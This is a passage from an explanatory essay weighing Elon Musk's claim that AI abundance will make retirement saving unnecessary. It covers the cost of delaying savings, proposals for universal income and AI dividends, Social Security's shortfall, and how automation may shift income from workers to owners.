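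According to the Pension Research Council's summary of her view, Mitchell thinks people still have to plan and save because optimistic scenarios may fail. Schrager says much the same in her column, which Advisor Perspectives (2026) also carried, and calls saving a "hedge against an uncertain future". She expects AI to leave humanity better off, perhaps after some financial bubbles. She concedes that Musk would be right if AI killed everyone, but says this possibility shouldn't dictate anyone's retirement strategy. Setting it aside is sensible if the chance is 1%, but much less obviously so at the odds Soares gives.

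Galli remarked that, after sixty years, the futures imagined in his childhood had come only partly true. If Musk's forecast also came only partly true, robots might make some things very cheap, but people without savings would still have to pay for rent and nursing care.

Ted Jenkin, the Fox News columnist who called Musk's advice reckless, makes this argument most fully. He has advised clients for almost 35 years, and he worries most that someone in their 30s or 40s might hear Musk, stop contributing to a 401(k) and lose years of growth. He calls this the "most dangerous part" of the message. Sanzenbacher, an economist who doubts Musk's timing, called the message "dangerous and misleading", according to Briefly's *Elon Musk said retirement savings 'won't matter' in 20 years*, a summary of the Business Insider article. Both used the word "dangerous", which also appeared in the November headline,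 although neither was among the three people Noude quoted.

The Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a shocking message on 401(k)s and Social Security* overstates the point by claiming that telling people not to save is safe only if abundance arrives "exactly when and how Musk expects it to". That claim isn't true for the youngest workers.

### What ten years of waiting costs

Suppose someone is 35 in 2026, believes Musk's forecast that money won't matter in 2036, and decides not to save before then. If the forecast is wrong, they will have to start saving at 45.

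Someone who saves $500 a month from age 35 until 67, at a real return (the return after inflation) of 5% a year, would have about $472,000 in today's money. If they started at 45, they would have about $240,000. They would have contributed $60,000 less but ended up with $232,000 less, because the earliest contributions have the longest time to grow. If they waited out the 20 years that Musk mentioned in January, they would start at 55 and reach 67 with about $98,000.

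| Age when saving starts | Savings at 67, from $500 a month | Monthly income at 67, with Social Security | Monthly saving needed to reach $472,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35 | $472,000 | $3,670 | $500 |
| 45 | $240,000 | $2,890 | $985 |
| 55 | $98,000 | $2,420 | $2,400 |
| 60 | $50,000 | $2,260 | $4,710 |

The income column adds the average Social Security benefit, which Terzo puts at $2,095, to a yearly withdrawal of 4% of the savings, a common rule of thumb for making money last about thirty years. The figures are before tax.

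These figures depend heavily on the return. At 3% instead of 5%, waiting from 35 to 45 costs about $135,000. Jenkin gives the example of a 40-year-old who stops saving for ten years and misses out on "hundreds of thousands of dollars". At $500 a month and 5%, the loss is about $181,000, so his claim holds for someone who saves a little more or earns a better return.

Many workers would also lose contributions from their employer. Employers commonly add 50 cents for each dollar a worker contributes, up to 6% of pay. Someone who earns $60,000 and saves $500 a month would get another $150 a month. Going without that money from 35 to 45 would leave them with about $70,000 less at 67, bringing the total shortfall to around $302,000.

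An employer's matching contribution is worth taking even for someone who thinks Musk is right. Suppose a worker puts in $300, the employer adds $150, and the worker withdraws all of it before age 59½. After the 10% penalty of $45, the worker has $405 before income tax. Without the contribution, the worker would have received $300 in taxable pay. The worker doesn't have to wait until 67 to benefit, but often can't withdraw the money until changing jobs, and some employers take back their share from people who leave within the first few years.

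The person who waited could still catch up at 45 and reach $472,000 by saving $985 a month instead of $500. Over the next 22 years they would pay in about $128,000 more than someone saving $500 a month, to make up for the $60,000 they spent earlier. In effect, they would have borrowed that $60,000 at 5% above inflation, which is expensive but not ruinous. At 60, catching up would take $4,710 a month, which is more than most people could spare and well above the legal limit on a worker's own 401(k) contributions.

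Catching up also requires a good wage. If AI has pushed down pay by 2036 without bringing abundance to everyone, the person who waited will need to save twice as much from a smaller income. Waiting for AI is a worse bet than putting off a pension for most other reasons, because an ordinary late starter faces less of that risk.

### The researchers who expected a nuclear war

James Ransom told Business Insider that researchers in the 1950s stopped saving because they expected a nuclear war, and later regretted it.

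He was probably thinking of RAND, a think tank with close ties to the Pentagon. Daniel Ellsberg, who later leaked the Pentagon Papers, went to work there in the late 1950s. In his 2017 memoir *The Doomsday Machine*, Ellsberg writes that he and Alain Enthoven, the youngest members of their department, didn't join the retirement plan because they didn't expect to live long enough to collect. Bunk's *Daniel Ellsberg Is Still Thinking About the Papers* also reports that Ellsberg didn't pay in, and quotes him calling the plan "extremely generous".

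Ellsberg expresses no regret about the pension when he tells this story. Ransom may have had other researchers in mind, or people may have added the regret as they retold it. Either way, Ellsberg was wrong to think he wouldn't live to collect the pension, since he died in 2023 at 92.

Ellsberg and his colleagues had read secret estimates that the Soviet Union could have several hundred long-range missiles within a few years. In 1961 a new intelligence estimate put the number at four. The group had far more information than the public, but some of it was wrong. People inside AI companies who expect abundance may also be wrong, which matters to anyone tempted to stop saving because of their forecasts.

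But we can't tell from one anecdote how often such people are wrong. We hear this one because the war didn't happen, and if it had, few people would have been left to say that Ellsberg was wise to skip his pension. His decision may even have been reasonable when he made it. President Kennedy later put the odds of war during the Cuban missile crisis at between one in three and even, so Ellsberg may have judged the risk correctly and been lucky. His reasoning was also closer to Soares's than to Musk's, because he expected to die rather than to become rich.

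Broader evidence suggests that fear of war affected saving. At the end of 1983, 52% of Americans told Gallup that the chance of a world war within ten years was 50% or higher. By 1989, that share had fallen to 29%. *Diminished Expectations of Nuclear War and Increased Personal Savings* (Russett and Slemrod, 1992) used telephone surveys from 1990 and found that the more people feared nuclear war, the less likely they were to be saving, even after adjusting for many demographic, economic and psychological differences.

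In *Fear of Nuclear War and Intercountry Differences in the Rate of Saving*, Slemrod also compared twenty rich countries from 1981 to 1984. He estimated that when the share of people who thought a world war likely was 10 percentage points higher, the private saving rate was 4.1 points lower. This estimate is implausibly large. If only those extra worriers had cut their saving, each would have had to cut it by around 41% of their income, and hardly anyone saves that much. Other differences between the countries probably explain part of the gap.

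The studies make Jenkin's worry about delay more plausible, because they suggest that ordinary people, not just analysts at RAND, save less when they doubt they will need the money. They don't show how the people who saved less fared in old age. Mitchell offers better evidence on regret, having studied older Americans who wish they had saved earlier and more. The Pension Research Council's *Why Older Americans Regret Not Saving Early and Enough* (2023) attributes much of the problem to people not realising how long they might live. Someone who trusted Musk would stop saving for a different reason, but might also reach old age unprepared.

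### How much weight the argument can bear

Failed forecasts from the past are weak evidence about AI. The futurists of Galli's childhood may have been guessing about machines that nobody knew how to build, whereas AI already does a good deal of paid work and is improving quickly. Anyone who judged AI in 2020 by its past failures would have badly underestimated what it could do by 2026. People also remember failed predictions more readily than those that came true and now seem ordinary.

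Musk's own record is more relevant, at least for judging his dates. In April 2019 he predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Tesla opened its first robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, with a small number of cars. He was right that robotaxis would come, but his date was at least five years too early and his number was much further off. This is a fair reason to add some years to any of his forecasts that depend on Tesla's robots, including his forecast of abundance.

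A more serious weakness is that knowing which error is worse isn't enough to decide how much to save. Being poor at 80 is worse than being frugal at 40 whether a person saves 5% of their pay or 30%. If avoiding the worse mistake were all that mattered, everyone should save at least half their income, but people don't plan that way. Roughly one in six Americans aged 35 will die before 67, and advisers neither treat this as a reason to skip a pension nor tell clients to ignore the present. Choosing an amount requires some view of how likely each future is, as well as how bad it would be.

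The argument is also much stronger for the first savings than for later ones. The average retired worker with no savings has the income floor of $2,095 a month, and $100,000 would add about $333, or 16%. For someone who already has $1 million, another $100,000 would raise monthly income by about 6%. A 50-year-old with a large pension pot could fully agree with Krueger and Mitchell and still decide to work less or help their children now.

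This argument can also be weak for households with little savings. In the Federal Reserve survey that Fortune (2026) cites, fewer than half of American adults said their savings could cover an expense of $2,000 or more. For many of these households, spending too little now is also a serious mistake, because someone who doesn't repair their car can lose their job. Jenkin's advice allows for this by including an emergency reserve and paying down expensive debt as well as funding retirement accounts. Paying off a credit card that charges 20% interest helps a household more than an investment that returns 5%, although an employer's contribution may still be worth taking first.

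The advisers' best reply is that a saver can change course more easily than someone who has spent the money. Jenkin comes closest to this when he writes that money buys "optionality", meaning the ability to have choices. By 2036, a 35-year-old who keeps saving will know far more about AI than anyone does now. They will have seen whether rents and medical bills fell, and whether Congress passed anything like a universal high income. If abundance is plainly on its way by then, they can stop saving at 45 and start spending the roughly $78,000 they have built up, less tax and penalties. If it has already arrived, the money is no use to them and they have lost ten years of extra spending. Someone who spent the $500 a month and finds that abundance isn't coming will have to save $985 a month to catch up, out of whatever they earn by then.

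## The second reason: abundance would have to reach people without savings

Musk's case against saving works only if people without savings get a share of the abundance, but his forecast is mostly about how much AI and robots will produce. Whether a retired person gets any of it depends on who owns the machines, what the owners charge, and what the government taxes and pays out. So someone can accept his forecast and still doubt his advice.

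### Making enough and sharing it

Three of the experts Business Insider interviewed in January raised this problem. Ekaterina Abramova thought a world without money worries would depend on governments sharing the wealth, and John Nosta said it would take political coordination. James Ransom said that societies have a poor record of redistributing the gains from technology.

Ransom's history needs a qualification. Ordinary people did become much richer as machines took over farming and manufacturing, but largely because employers still needed workers and had to pay them more, and because competition pushed prices down. If robots did nearly all the work, as Musk expects, wages would no longer spread the gains. Governments would have to spread them deliberately, and on a much larger scale than the labour market did.

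A reporter raised this objection with Musk at the White House on 29 September 2026. According to *"AI, or SI, pardon me" will give you better healthcare* (Stanciuc, 2026), Musk told reporters that with robots and superintelligence "everyone in the world can have better medical care than anyone here". A reporter called back, "Not if they haven't got a job." Musk replied that jobs have always changed, which didn't explain who would pay.

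American healthcare shows that abundance doesn't automatically reach everyone. Stanciuc notes that Americans spent $14,775 each on it in 2024, almost twice the average in comparable rich countries, yet about 26.7 million of them were uninsured for all of 2025. Very few of the uninsured are over 65, though, because Congress created Medicare for that age group in 1965. The example therefore also gives Musk's claim some support, since American voters have been more willing to provide for the old than for almost anyone else, and a pensioner in a very rich country may have better prospects than a jobless 40-year-old.

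The investor Vinod Khosla is a useful critic because he expects much the same technology as Musk. When Musk said that money wouldn't matter in 2036, Khosla replied on X that this was true "only if the politics permits this great abundance" (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Elon Musk's vision of a post-money future got mocked*). In his 2024 essay *AI*, Khosla predicts that AI will be able to do 80% of the work in 80% of jobs, and that labour will lose value relative to capital. He warns that a small elite could thrive while everyone else struggles, especially in "a democracy that drifts without strong policy".

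Khosla is still optimistic that there will be more than enough wealth for everyone, and he thinks voters can insist on a share because capitalism exists only with their permission. But he expects a transition of 10 to 25 years that "could be very messy". A 50-year-old in 2026 would probably retire in the middle of it.

### What a universal high income would need

For a universal high income to replace a pension, it needs a payer and a source of funding, Congress has to pass a law, and the payments have to start before people would have needed their savings. Musk has addressed the first requirement by naming the federal government as the payer. He repeated the proposal in June, calling for direct payments from the Treasury (Mullick, 2026, *Elon Musk proposes direct Treasury payments to Americans in AI-driven economy*).

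In July Musk told The Economist that the Treasury should "issue people checks". *Elon Musk Wanted Trillions Cut From Washington* (Barrington, 2026) points out that he gave no amount, eligibility rules, source of funding, timetable or draft law. Under the US Constitution, the Treasury can't issue the checks unless Congress approves the money.

Musk hasn't said who would be eligible for the payments, so retired people can't be sure of receiving them. In April he presented the payments as a remedy for unemployment, and retired people aren't unemployed. The word "universal" suggests he would include pensioners, but Congress could easily limit the programme to displaced workers and leave retired people on Social Security.

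Adam Bergman of IRA Financial used $50,000 a person as an example when he criticised the idea. Paying that to each of the roughly 270 million adults in the United States would cost about $13.5 trillion. That is about two-fifths of the roughly $32 trillion of goods and services the country produces a year, and nearly twice the $7 trillion that Barrington gives for all federal spending in the 2025 fiscal year.

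| Yearly payment per adult | Yearly cost | Share of current US output | Growth needed before it costs the same share as Social Security does now | Time needed at 10% growth a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $12,000 | $3.2 trillion | 10% | 1.9 times | 7 years |
| $25,140 (the average retired worker's benefit) | $6.8 trillion | 21% | 4 times | 15 years |
| $50,000 | $13.5 trillion | 42% | 8 times | 22 years |

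These are gross costs in today's money, for today's number of adults. The net cost would be lower if the payments replaced existing benefits or if the government taxed some of the money back from high earners. The last column assumes growth that China sustained for about three decades but the United States has never sustained for long. Even at that rate, it would take until about 2048 for payments of $50,000 per adult to cost as small a share of output as Social Security does. Voters might accept a higher cost, in which case the payments could start sooner.

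Bergman also objected that the money would push up prices, as he believes the stimulus payments did during the Covid pandemic. "If you give everyone $50,000, you're just going to create more inflation," he told GOBankingRates. Musk argued in an April post, quoted by The Washington Times (2026), that output would grow by far more than the money supply. Either could be right, because the payments would probably cause inflation if they arrived before the extra goods existed, but needn't if they arrived afterwards.

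Judging by Musk's own numbers, there probably won't be enough goods for a while. If US output rose by the 20% to 30% he expects from AI without robots, the country would produce an extra $6.4 trillion to $9.6 trillion a year, well short of the $13.5 trillion needed to give every adult $50,000. So newly created money couldn't safely pay for a high income until robots arrived in large numbers. The government could tax people instead, which would move spending from one group to another and carry less risk of inflation. But Musk agreed with Diamandis in January that his idea wasn't about taxation.

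### What politicians and AI companies have proposed

In February 2025 Donald Trump said he was considering paying Americans 20% of the savings from DOGE, the federal cost-cutting drive that Musk led. Barrington reports that households could have received up to $5,000, but only if DOGE had saved $2 trillion. The payments never became law, and the federal audit office later found that it couldn't verify the claimed savings for 96% of the grants it examined. A household that had spent the $5,000 in advance would have had to cover it from its own money. People who relied on a future universal high income would take roughly the same risk.

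In 2026 discussion turned to giving the public a share in AI companies. *US officials explore an AI dividend for American households* (Chen, 2026) reported in June that senior officials were considering whether the government could take stakes in leading AI firms and pass on the proceeds. Trump said around the same time that "pieces could be given to the American public", but he didn't say how large the pieces would be or what anyone would receive.

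Senator Bernie Sanders went furthest by publishing the text of a bill. According to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026), AI companies with more than $200 million in annual sales would pay a one-time tax by handing half their shares to a public fund. Each year, the government could spend up to 5% of the fund's average market value on payments to the public and on needs such as housing and healthcare. Sanders expected the first payments to be about $1,000 per person a year.

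That is about $83 a month, or 4% of the average retired worker's benefit. Paying $1,000 to each of roughly 340 million people would cost $340 billion, so under the 5% rule the fund would have to hold almost $7 trillion of shares before it spent anything on housing or healthcare. The fund couldn't sell the shares, so the cash would have to come from company dividends, and Sanders acknowledged that many AI firms don't make a profit yet. Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

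One advantage of the design over a fixed payment is that it would pay more if AI companies became more profitable. *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders* (Knight, 2026) reports that Sam Altman said in May he no longer believed fixed cash payments alone would be enough, and that he now favours giving citizens a stake in what AI produces. But Sanders's payment would have to grow 25-fold to match the average Social Security benefit.

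Alaska has run something similar since 1982, paying residents a yearly dividend from a fund built on oil revenue. The dividend shows that an American government can share a windfall with everyone, rich or poor, for decades, but politicians can also cut it. In 2016, when oil revenue had fallen, the governor reduced it by about half. The 2025 payment was $1,000, far less than a retiree needs to live on for a year.

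Rupert Carlyon, who founded the New Zealand pension provider Koura, doubts that rich people would agree to fund a universal income. He told RNZ's *Should you take Elon Musk's advice not to save for retirement?* (2026) that they had shown no desire to pay higher taxes for it. One exception is Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic. He wrote in June that governments could pay for long-term income support by taxing "relevant companies", presumably including his own, or by raising the tax on capital gains, the profit people make when they sell shares and other assets.

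However, a company risks little by supporting a tax that nobody has enacted. Zuckerman (2026) suggests in *Should Trump set up an AI sovereign wealth fund?* that Anthropic and OpenAI may see public ownership partly as insurance against regulation, Chinese competition and their struggle to make a profit. Those motives would be a reason to expect the companies to bargain hard over the details, but they wouldn't make a public fund a bad idea.

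None of these plans had become law by late 2026. Congress can move quickly. In March 2020, as the pandemic closed businesses, it approved payments of up to $1,200 an adult, and the first money reached people within about three weeks. Mass unemployment caused by AI might produce the same urgency. But the $1,200 payments were one-off and funded by borrowing, and a retired person needs an income every month for twenty or thirty years.

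### Relying on a promise nobody has made

Bergman thinks people shouldn't rely on the government for a retirement income. He told GOBankingRates that Social Security could "go bankrupt in the next five years", and that giving free money to people of all ages was "crazy" because "we don't have the money to pay for it". The last point is true of the economy in 2026, but Musk is talking about a much larger one. Bergman's better point is about how governments behave, since Congress hasn't fixed the well-known shortfall in the public pension Americans already have.

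Dean Anderson, the founder of the New Zealand investment firm Kernel Wealth, gave a fuller version of this warning. He told RNZ that Musk's followers would be trusting "future governments or trillionaires" to redesign "centuries of incentives, tax systems, capital ownership, and welfare". The new system would also have to be reliable and fair and work "for you personally". Anderson said this was "not a plan". (Like Bergman, he earns money when people invest.)

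The word "personally" is important to the argument because a country could share its wealth generously on average and still leave out particular people, such as a recent immigrant or someone who had spent years caring for a parent and didn't meet a work requirement. Someone deciding whether to save has to consider whether a system that nobody has designed yet would cover them.

New Zealand already pays a universal pension. Long-term residents receive it from 65, whether or not they worked or saved, and general taxes fund most of it. So a government can do something like what Musk describes, at least for older people and at a modest level. But most of the leading AI companies are American or Chinese. A US programme funded by taxing them wouldn't pay people in New Zealand, and New Zealand would find it much harder than the US to tax their profits. Musk promised better medical care to "everyone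 in the world", but the only payer he has named is the US government.

Shamubeel Eaqub, chief economist at the New Zealand fund manager Simplicity, told RNZ that creating wealth and distributing it were different things, and that "we just don't have the mechanisms to make everyone equally well off". That is a higher standard than Musk's claim requires, because retired people need only enough to live on comfortably, and a very rich society could provide that while remaining extremely unequal.

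### What Americans would have to live on now

Until a new programme exists, people who retire without savings will rely mainly on Social Security, which is likely to face cuts. Geoffrey Sanzenbacher told Business Insider that this made Musk's words "especially dangerous", according to Briefly. People who stopped saving would depend more on Social Security just as it paid out less.

The Social Security Administration's *Social Security Board of Trustees* (2026), a press release of 9 June, projects that the main trust fund, which pays retired workers and survivors, will run out in the last quarter of 2032. Its income would then cover only 78% of benefits. Some reports give 2034 and 83%. Those figures combine the retirement fund with the better-funded disability fund, but Congress would have to change the law before one fund could pay the other's benefits.

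"Bankrupt" is therefore the wrong word, since workers would still be contributing and most of each benefit would still be paid. But a 22% cut is severe. It would reduce the average retired worker's benefit from $2,095 a month to about $1,634 in today's money, or about $1,431 after the standard Medicare premium.

A retired person would need about $138,000 in savings to replace the missing $461 a month by withdrawing 4% a year. Someone who waited until 55, following Musk's longer timetable, and then saved $500 a month would have about $98,000 at 67. Even if they used all of it to make up for the cut, they would be worse off than a person with no savings is today.

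Congress probably won't let the whole cut happen overnight. In 1983, when the retirement fund was months from running out, Congress raised taxes and agreed to lift the age for a full pension gradually from 65 to 67. Retired people kept most of what they had expected, and the higher pension age applied only to people then about 45 or younger. If Congress does the same, younger workers will again bear much of the cost, and they also have the most reason to take Musk's timetable seriously.

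The Social Security Trustees' longer-term projection is worse, with the combined funds' income covering only 65% of costs by 2100 if the law stays the same. Scott Bessent is one of the trustees. Seven weeks before he sided with Musk on Fox News, he and the other trustees urged Congress to address the shortfall promptly so that workers would have time to adjust.

Alicia Munnell complained that Musk doesn't know how much people depend on Social Security and their 401(k)s. Workers themselves seem to underestimate it, judging by Terzo's figures on how many expect Social Security to be a major source of income and how many retirees call it their main one. Many households have little else to retire on. Moneywise reports that almost half of households in the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey had no retirement savings and only about a quarter had more than $100,000. These figures cover households of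 all ages, so some of those with nothing were young and had time to save.

The latest edition of the survey, the Federal Reserve's *Changes in U.S. Family Finances from 2022 to 2025* (2026), came out in October. Median net worth, what the middle family owns minus what it owes, rose 2% over the three years, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Families 75 and Older See Median Net Worth Rise 37%* (2026). The median rose 37% for families headed by someone 75 or older and fell 23% for the youngest families. ABC News' *Americans 75 and older are wealthiest age group, Fed survey finds* (2026) attributes the older families' gains partly to the stock market.

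So the young people with the best chance of seeing abundance before they retire also have less to fall back on than young people three years earlier. Musk's advice changes nothing for households with no retirement savings, because they weren't saving anyway. They would gain the most from the universal high income he predicts and would be the poorest if it never came.

### Whether fast growth would rescue the public pension

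The best reply to Sanzenbacher is that an economy transformed by AI could easily afford Social Security. Amodei wrote in his June essay that "fast economic growth should create the tax base for shared prosperity", and Social Security's shortfall is small next to the abundance Musk forecasts. The Social Security Trustees' *2026 OASDI Trustees Report* (2026) puts the average shortfall over the next 75 years at about 1.5% of US output. If AI doubled output, Congress could close that gap while barely slowing the rise in anyone's living standards.

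The trustees haven't assumed anything like this. They raised their forecast for growth in average real earnings over the next decade by 0.28 percentage points a year, which improved the programme's finances. But lower birth rates, lower immigration and a tax cut outweighed that improvement, and the projected shortfall grew. If AI raises wages much faster than the trustees expect, the fund could last well beyond 2032.

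But abundance would have to raise wages to help Social Security. The program took in $1.45 trillion in 2025, of which $1.32 trillion, or about 91%, came from payroll tax, according to the Social Security Administration. Workers and employers together pay 12.4% of each wage, up to a yearly limit. The tax doesn't apply to company profits, dividends or capital gains. The trustees' figures imply that taxed wages are about 34% of US output. If AI doubled output while that share fell to 17%, the tax would raise no more than it does now. If the share fell to 10%, the tax would raise about 40% less than now, even with output doubled.

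Musk and Khosla both expect changes that would lower the share. Khosla, an early investor in OpenAI, told Fortune (2026) that the balance of income between labour and capital would tilt dramatically. However, wages might hold up for years if people are still needed for the parts of jobs that AI can't do. But the more completely Musk's forecast comes true, the less money the present system would collect.

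Falling prices wouldn't solve this problem. By law, Social Security benefits go up when prices rise but aren't cut when prices fall, so if prices halved, $2,095 a month would buy twice as much without any political action. But once the fund has run out, benefits can't exceed what the payroll tax brings in. If total wages also halved, so would that revenue, and retired people could buy no more than before. If average wages fell, new retirees' first benefits would also be lower, because the formula depends on those wages.

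Congress could solve this by paying pensions out of taxes on profits and capital as well as wages. It already does something similar for Medicare, where general taxes cover about three-quarters of the cost of insurance for doctors' bills. Khosla, in *We will need a new tax code for the wealth AI creates*, wants to replace what he calls a 1950s tax code with one designed for the 2030s. He says this would need no new institutions, which is true, but taxes on profits and capital are hard to collect. Shareholders can put off capital gains tax until they sell, and companies can move profits abroad. The risk of avoidance is why Sanders's bill includes rules against leaving the country to escape his tax.

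If owners of capital received most of the income, they would also have more money to fight such a tax. But voters who no longer earned much from work would outnumber them, and older Americans vote at high rates. Khosla is betting that the voters will win, and he may well be right in the long run. But a person who retired with no savings before such a tax passed would have to live on whatever benefits the payroll tax could still fund.

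## The third reason: savings may be worth more if AI succeeds

If AI moves income from wages to profits, the payroll tax will raise less, but people who own shares will do well, and most people with a 401(k) own some. Most people can acquire shares only by saving, so the advisers have an argument for saving that works even if Musk is right that machines will do the work.

### Who makes the argument

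Adam Bergman makes this argument most directly, in the rebuttal on the website of his firm, IRA Financial. He writes that artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at virtually any mental task, "makes the case for asset ownership stronger, not weaker." He supposes that AGI and robots together replace most human labour. Income would then go to whoever owns the machines and the patents, and everyone else would depend on redistribution.

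The firm, which oversees more than $8 billion of savings, sells "self-directed" retirement accounts. These can hold assets that most 401(k)s don't offer, such as property and stakes in private companies. So Bergman is recommending much the same assets that his customers open accounts to buy.

Bergman also accuses Musk of contradicting himself, because someone who expected ownership to become irrelevant wouldn't be building factories and companies. Dean Anderson of Kernel Wealth made the same point to RNZ (2026), saying that Musk "places all value on owning assets". This is weak evidence, because Musk has to own factories to build the robots, whatever happens to money afterwards.

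Conor Kelly said in Noude's report that abundance would make property and other scarce things more valuable, presumably because people who spend almost nothing on food, clothes and cars will have more money left to bid for scarce things.

Schrager considers two ways AI could go well. AI might resemble railways and electricity, which transformed life while American growth averaged just under 2% a year between 1850 and 1929. Share prices would rise, but probably not by enough to make up for how little Americans have saved. Or AI might speed up innovation. Markets would also do well then, but people would live longer and have more years to pay for. She doubts that robots can replace human company in old age, and expects carers' wages to rise.

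Schrager and Bergman agree about saving for nearly opposite reasons. Schrager thinks some human work will become more expensive, in which case retired people will need money to pay carers. Bergman thinks labour in general will lose value. If so, retired people will need assets because wages won't support anyone.

### How income would move from workers to owners

American businesses paid workers $52.80 of every $100 of output in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest share since records began in 1947, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*. Most of the rest went to owners, though some went to taxes and replacing worn-out equipment.

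Suppose AI doubles output to $200 and the workers' share falls to 30%. Workers would get $60, slightly more than before, while the rest of the income would triple to $140. If their share fell to 20%, they would get $40 and be poorer than before, even though output had doubled. Whether workers end up worse off therefore depends on how much the economy grows as well as how far their share falls.

Workers' share of income would fall because machines could run without them. *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay by Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, explains this with hammers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as hammers pile up, each one earns its owner less and hands become more valuable. This has kept owners from taking an ever larger share of income. But if robots can swing the hammers, owners can keep adding both together, which removes the limit. Trammell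 expects nearly all income to go to owners eventually.

The elasticity of substitution measures how easily firms can swap machines for workers. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI lowers labour's share of income if the elasticity is above one and raises it if the elasticity is below one. In the paper's main example, a 10% increase in the stock of AI raises wages by 0.35% and output by 1.38%, so labour's share falls by 1%.

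Average wages can also be misleading. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, model "artificial labour", which does a worker's job but which investors can own and multiply like any other capital. In their model, total wages can shrink near full automation because few jobs remain, while pay in those jobs holds steady or rises. Someone who kept their job might not need much income from their investments, but nobody can be sure of keeping theirs.

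Restrepo's *We Won't be Missed* (2025) models an economy in which computers can do all valuable work. A wage then settles at the cost of the computing that would replace the worker, and labour's share of the economy approaches zero. But as *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) points out, total wages in this model never fall below their level before AGI. People who live on wages would fall far behind people who own assets, but wouldn't necessarily become poorer than they are now. Bergman calls saving and investing "survival skills", which goes further than Restrepo's model supports.

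Although retired people have no wages to lose, the shift would still affect them. Lower pay during their working years would leave them less to save, and Social Security depends on other people's wages.

### Reasons to think workers will keep their share

Walking and gripping have long been harder to automate than mathematics. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) adds this to Restrepo's model and finds that workers can keep a share of income indefinitely if essential physical work stays expensive enough to automate. This gives Musk's claim little support, because the abundance he predicts depends on robots doing that work. If workers keep their share for this reason, people will still need pensions as they do now.

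People may also go on paying for human company even when robots can do everything. Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), also by Trammell, gives the example of someone who can get up to ten units of satisfaction from machine-made goods, and at most one from things only people can provide, such as concerts. As machine-made goods become plentiful, an extra one adds almost no satisfaction, so this person ends up spending nearly all their money on concerts. Labour's share of income rises towards 100%, even though most of the person's satisfaction still comes from machine-made goods.

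Trammell doubts this will happen, because other things will stay scarce too and machines will keep producing new goods that people want. In June 2026 he told Patel that a Mongolian economist of the distant past might have expected people to tire of yurts and yoghurt and spend all their money on singers, but people found other things to buy.

Alex Imas, an economist at Google DeepMind who took part in the same interview, is less sure. He described an experiment in which people paid much more for a unique art print by a person than for one made by AI. When there were 500 copies, the human print lost much of its value and the AI print lost none. He thinks people were paying for a connection with the artist, and that they may also value a connection with the doctor who gives them a diagnosis. But he said economists don't have the data to tell how many jobs this would protect.

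Care in old age seems a likely candidate for the one thing that AI doesn't make cheap. If Imas is right about it, Schrager's prediction about carers' wages looks right, and retired people will be among the main customers for that care.

### What has happened to wages so far

The labour share was 63.9% in early 2000, according to *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026), so it has fallen by about 11 points. Another measure, pay and benefits as a share of all US income, fell to 49.6% in the third quarter of 2026. Main Street Independent (2026) reports in *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers got less than half.

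AI can't have caused most of the fall in workers' share of income, because much of it came before companies used AI widely. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the economist Gregory Daco attributes recent productivity gains mainly to older automation, cost-cutting and capital spending. Imas even mentioned research that finds no long-term fall if the accounting rules stay the same.

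The economists Makridis and Johnston tried to isolate AI's effect by comparing American industries whose jobs were more or less exposed to it. By 2024, a typical step up in exposure went with 10% more output and 3.9% more jobs, but only 4.8% more total pay. Workers usually receive about 60 cents of each dollar these industries produce, but they got only about 29 cents of each extra dollar. The gap opened in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Makridis and Johnston attribute it to earlier AI tools, but the pandemic may have helped these industries for reasons unrelated to AI.

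Other studies find smaller or narrower effects. *AI innovation and the labor share in European regions* (Minniti, Prettner and Venturini, 2025) estimates that each doubling of a region's AI innovation lowers the labour share by 0.5% to 1.6%, or less than one percentage point. *AI-Assisted Programming and Labor Demand* (Raymond and Dillon, 2026) found, in a study of 5,414 firms, that adopting an AI coding assistant cut technical hiring by 29% after a year, mostly in junior roles, without increasing departures. A policy brief from SIEPR, an economics institute at Stanford University, reports that employment grew by 10% over two years at firms that adopted AI.

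AI can also hold down wages without replacing workers. In *AI, Rising Inequality and Rising Oligarchy*, Krugman (2026) argues that data centres are taking investment away from housing and factories, which employ far more people per dollar spent. He expects slower wage growth rather than mass unemployment.

So there is some evidence that AI is shifting income towards owners, but nothing yet like the collapse in wages that Bergman's argument assumes. Studies that end in 2024 also provide little evidence about the effects of much more capable systems, let alone robots.

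### Things that stay scarce

Michael Saylor, the billionaire founder of the software company Strategy, agrees with Musk that AI could make necessities very cheap or free. He still thinks money will matter, because people will compete for whatever remains scarce. "Everybody doesn't get a Hampton's house," he said on the podcast *Diary of a CEO*, referring to the expensive beach towns near New York. *Elon Musk says AI will make money disappear* (Fore, 2026) quotes him calling people "status-oriented animals" who would want a house twice as big if everyone had one. Strategy has built its business around Bitcoin, whose supply is capped, so Saylor gains if people seek scarce assets.

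Status goods differ from food or medicine because part of their appeal is that other people don't have them, so robots can't satisfy everyone's wish for a private beach by making more. Fortune (2025) raised a similar problem for Musk by asking who would get the larger home in the better location if money disappeared. A lottery or a waiting list could decide, but many people would then miss out on what they wanted, even though Musk promised they would have it.

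Saylor's point refutes the claim that everyone can have everything. It is a weaker objection to the claim that saving for retirement is pointless, because hardly anyone is saving for a house in the Hamptons, and a person with free food, housing and medical care could retire happily without one. But some scarce things, such as a flat near the grandchildren, matter even to people who don't care about status. If everyone received the same universal income, people with savings could outbid the rest for these things.

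Saving to get ahead of other people can be sensible for one household, but this advantage would disappear if everyone followed the advice. If all the people bidding for a flat had saved an extra $100,000, the price would rise and the flat would still go to only one of them.

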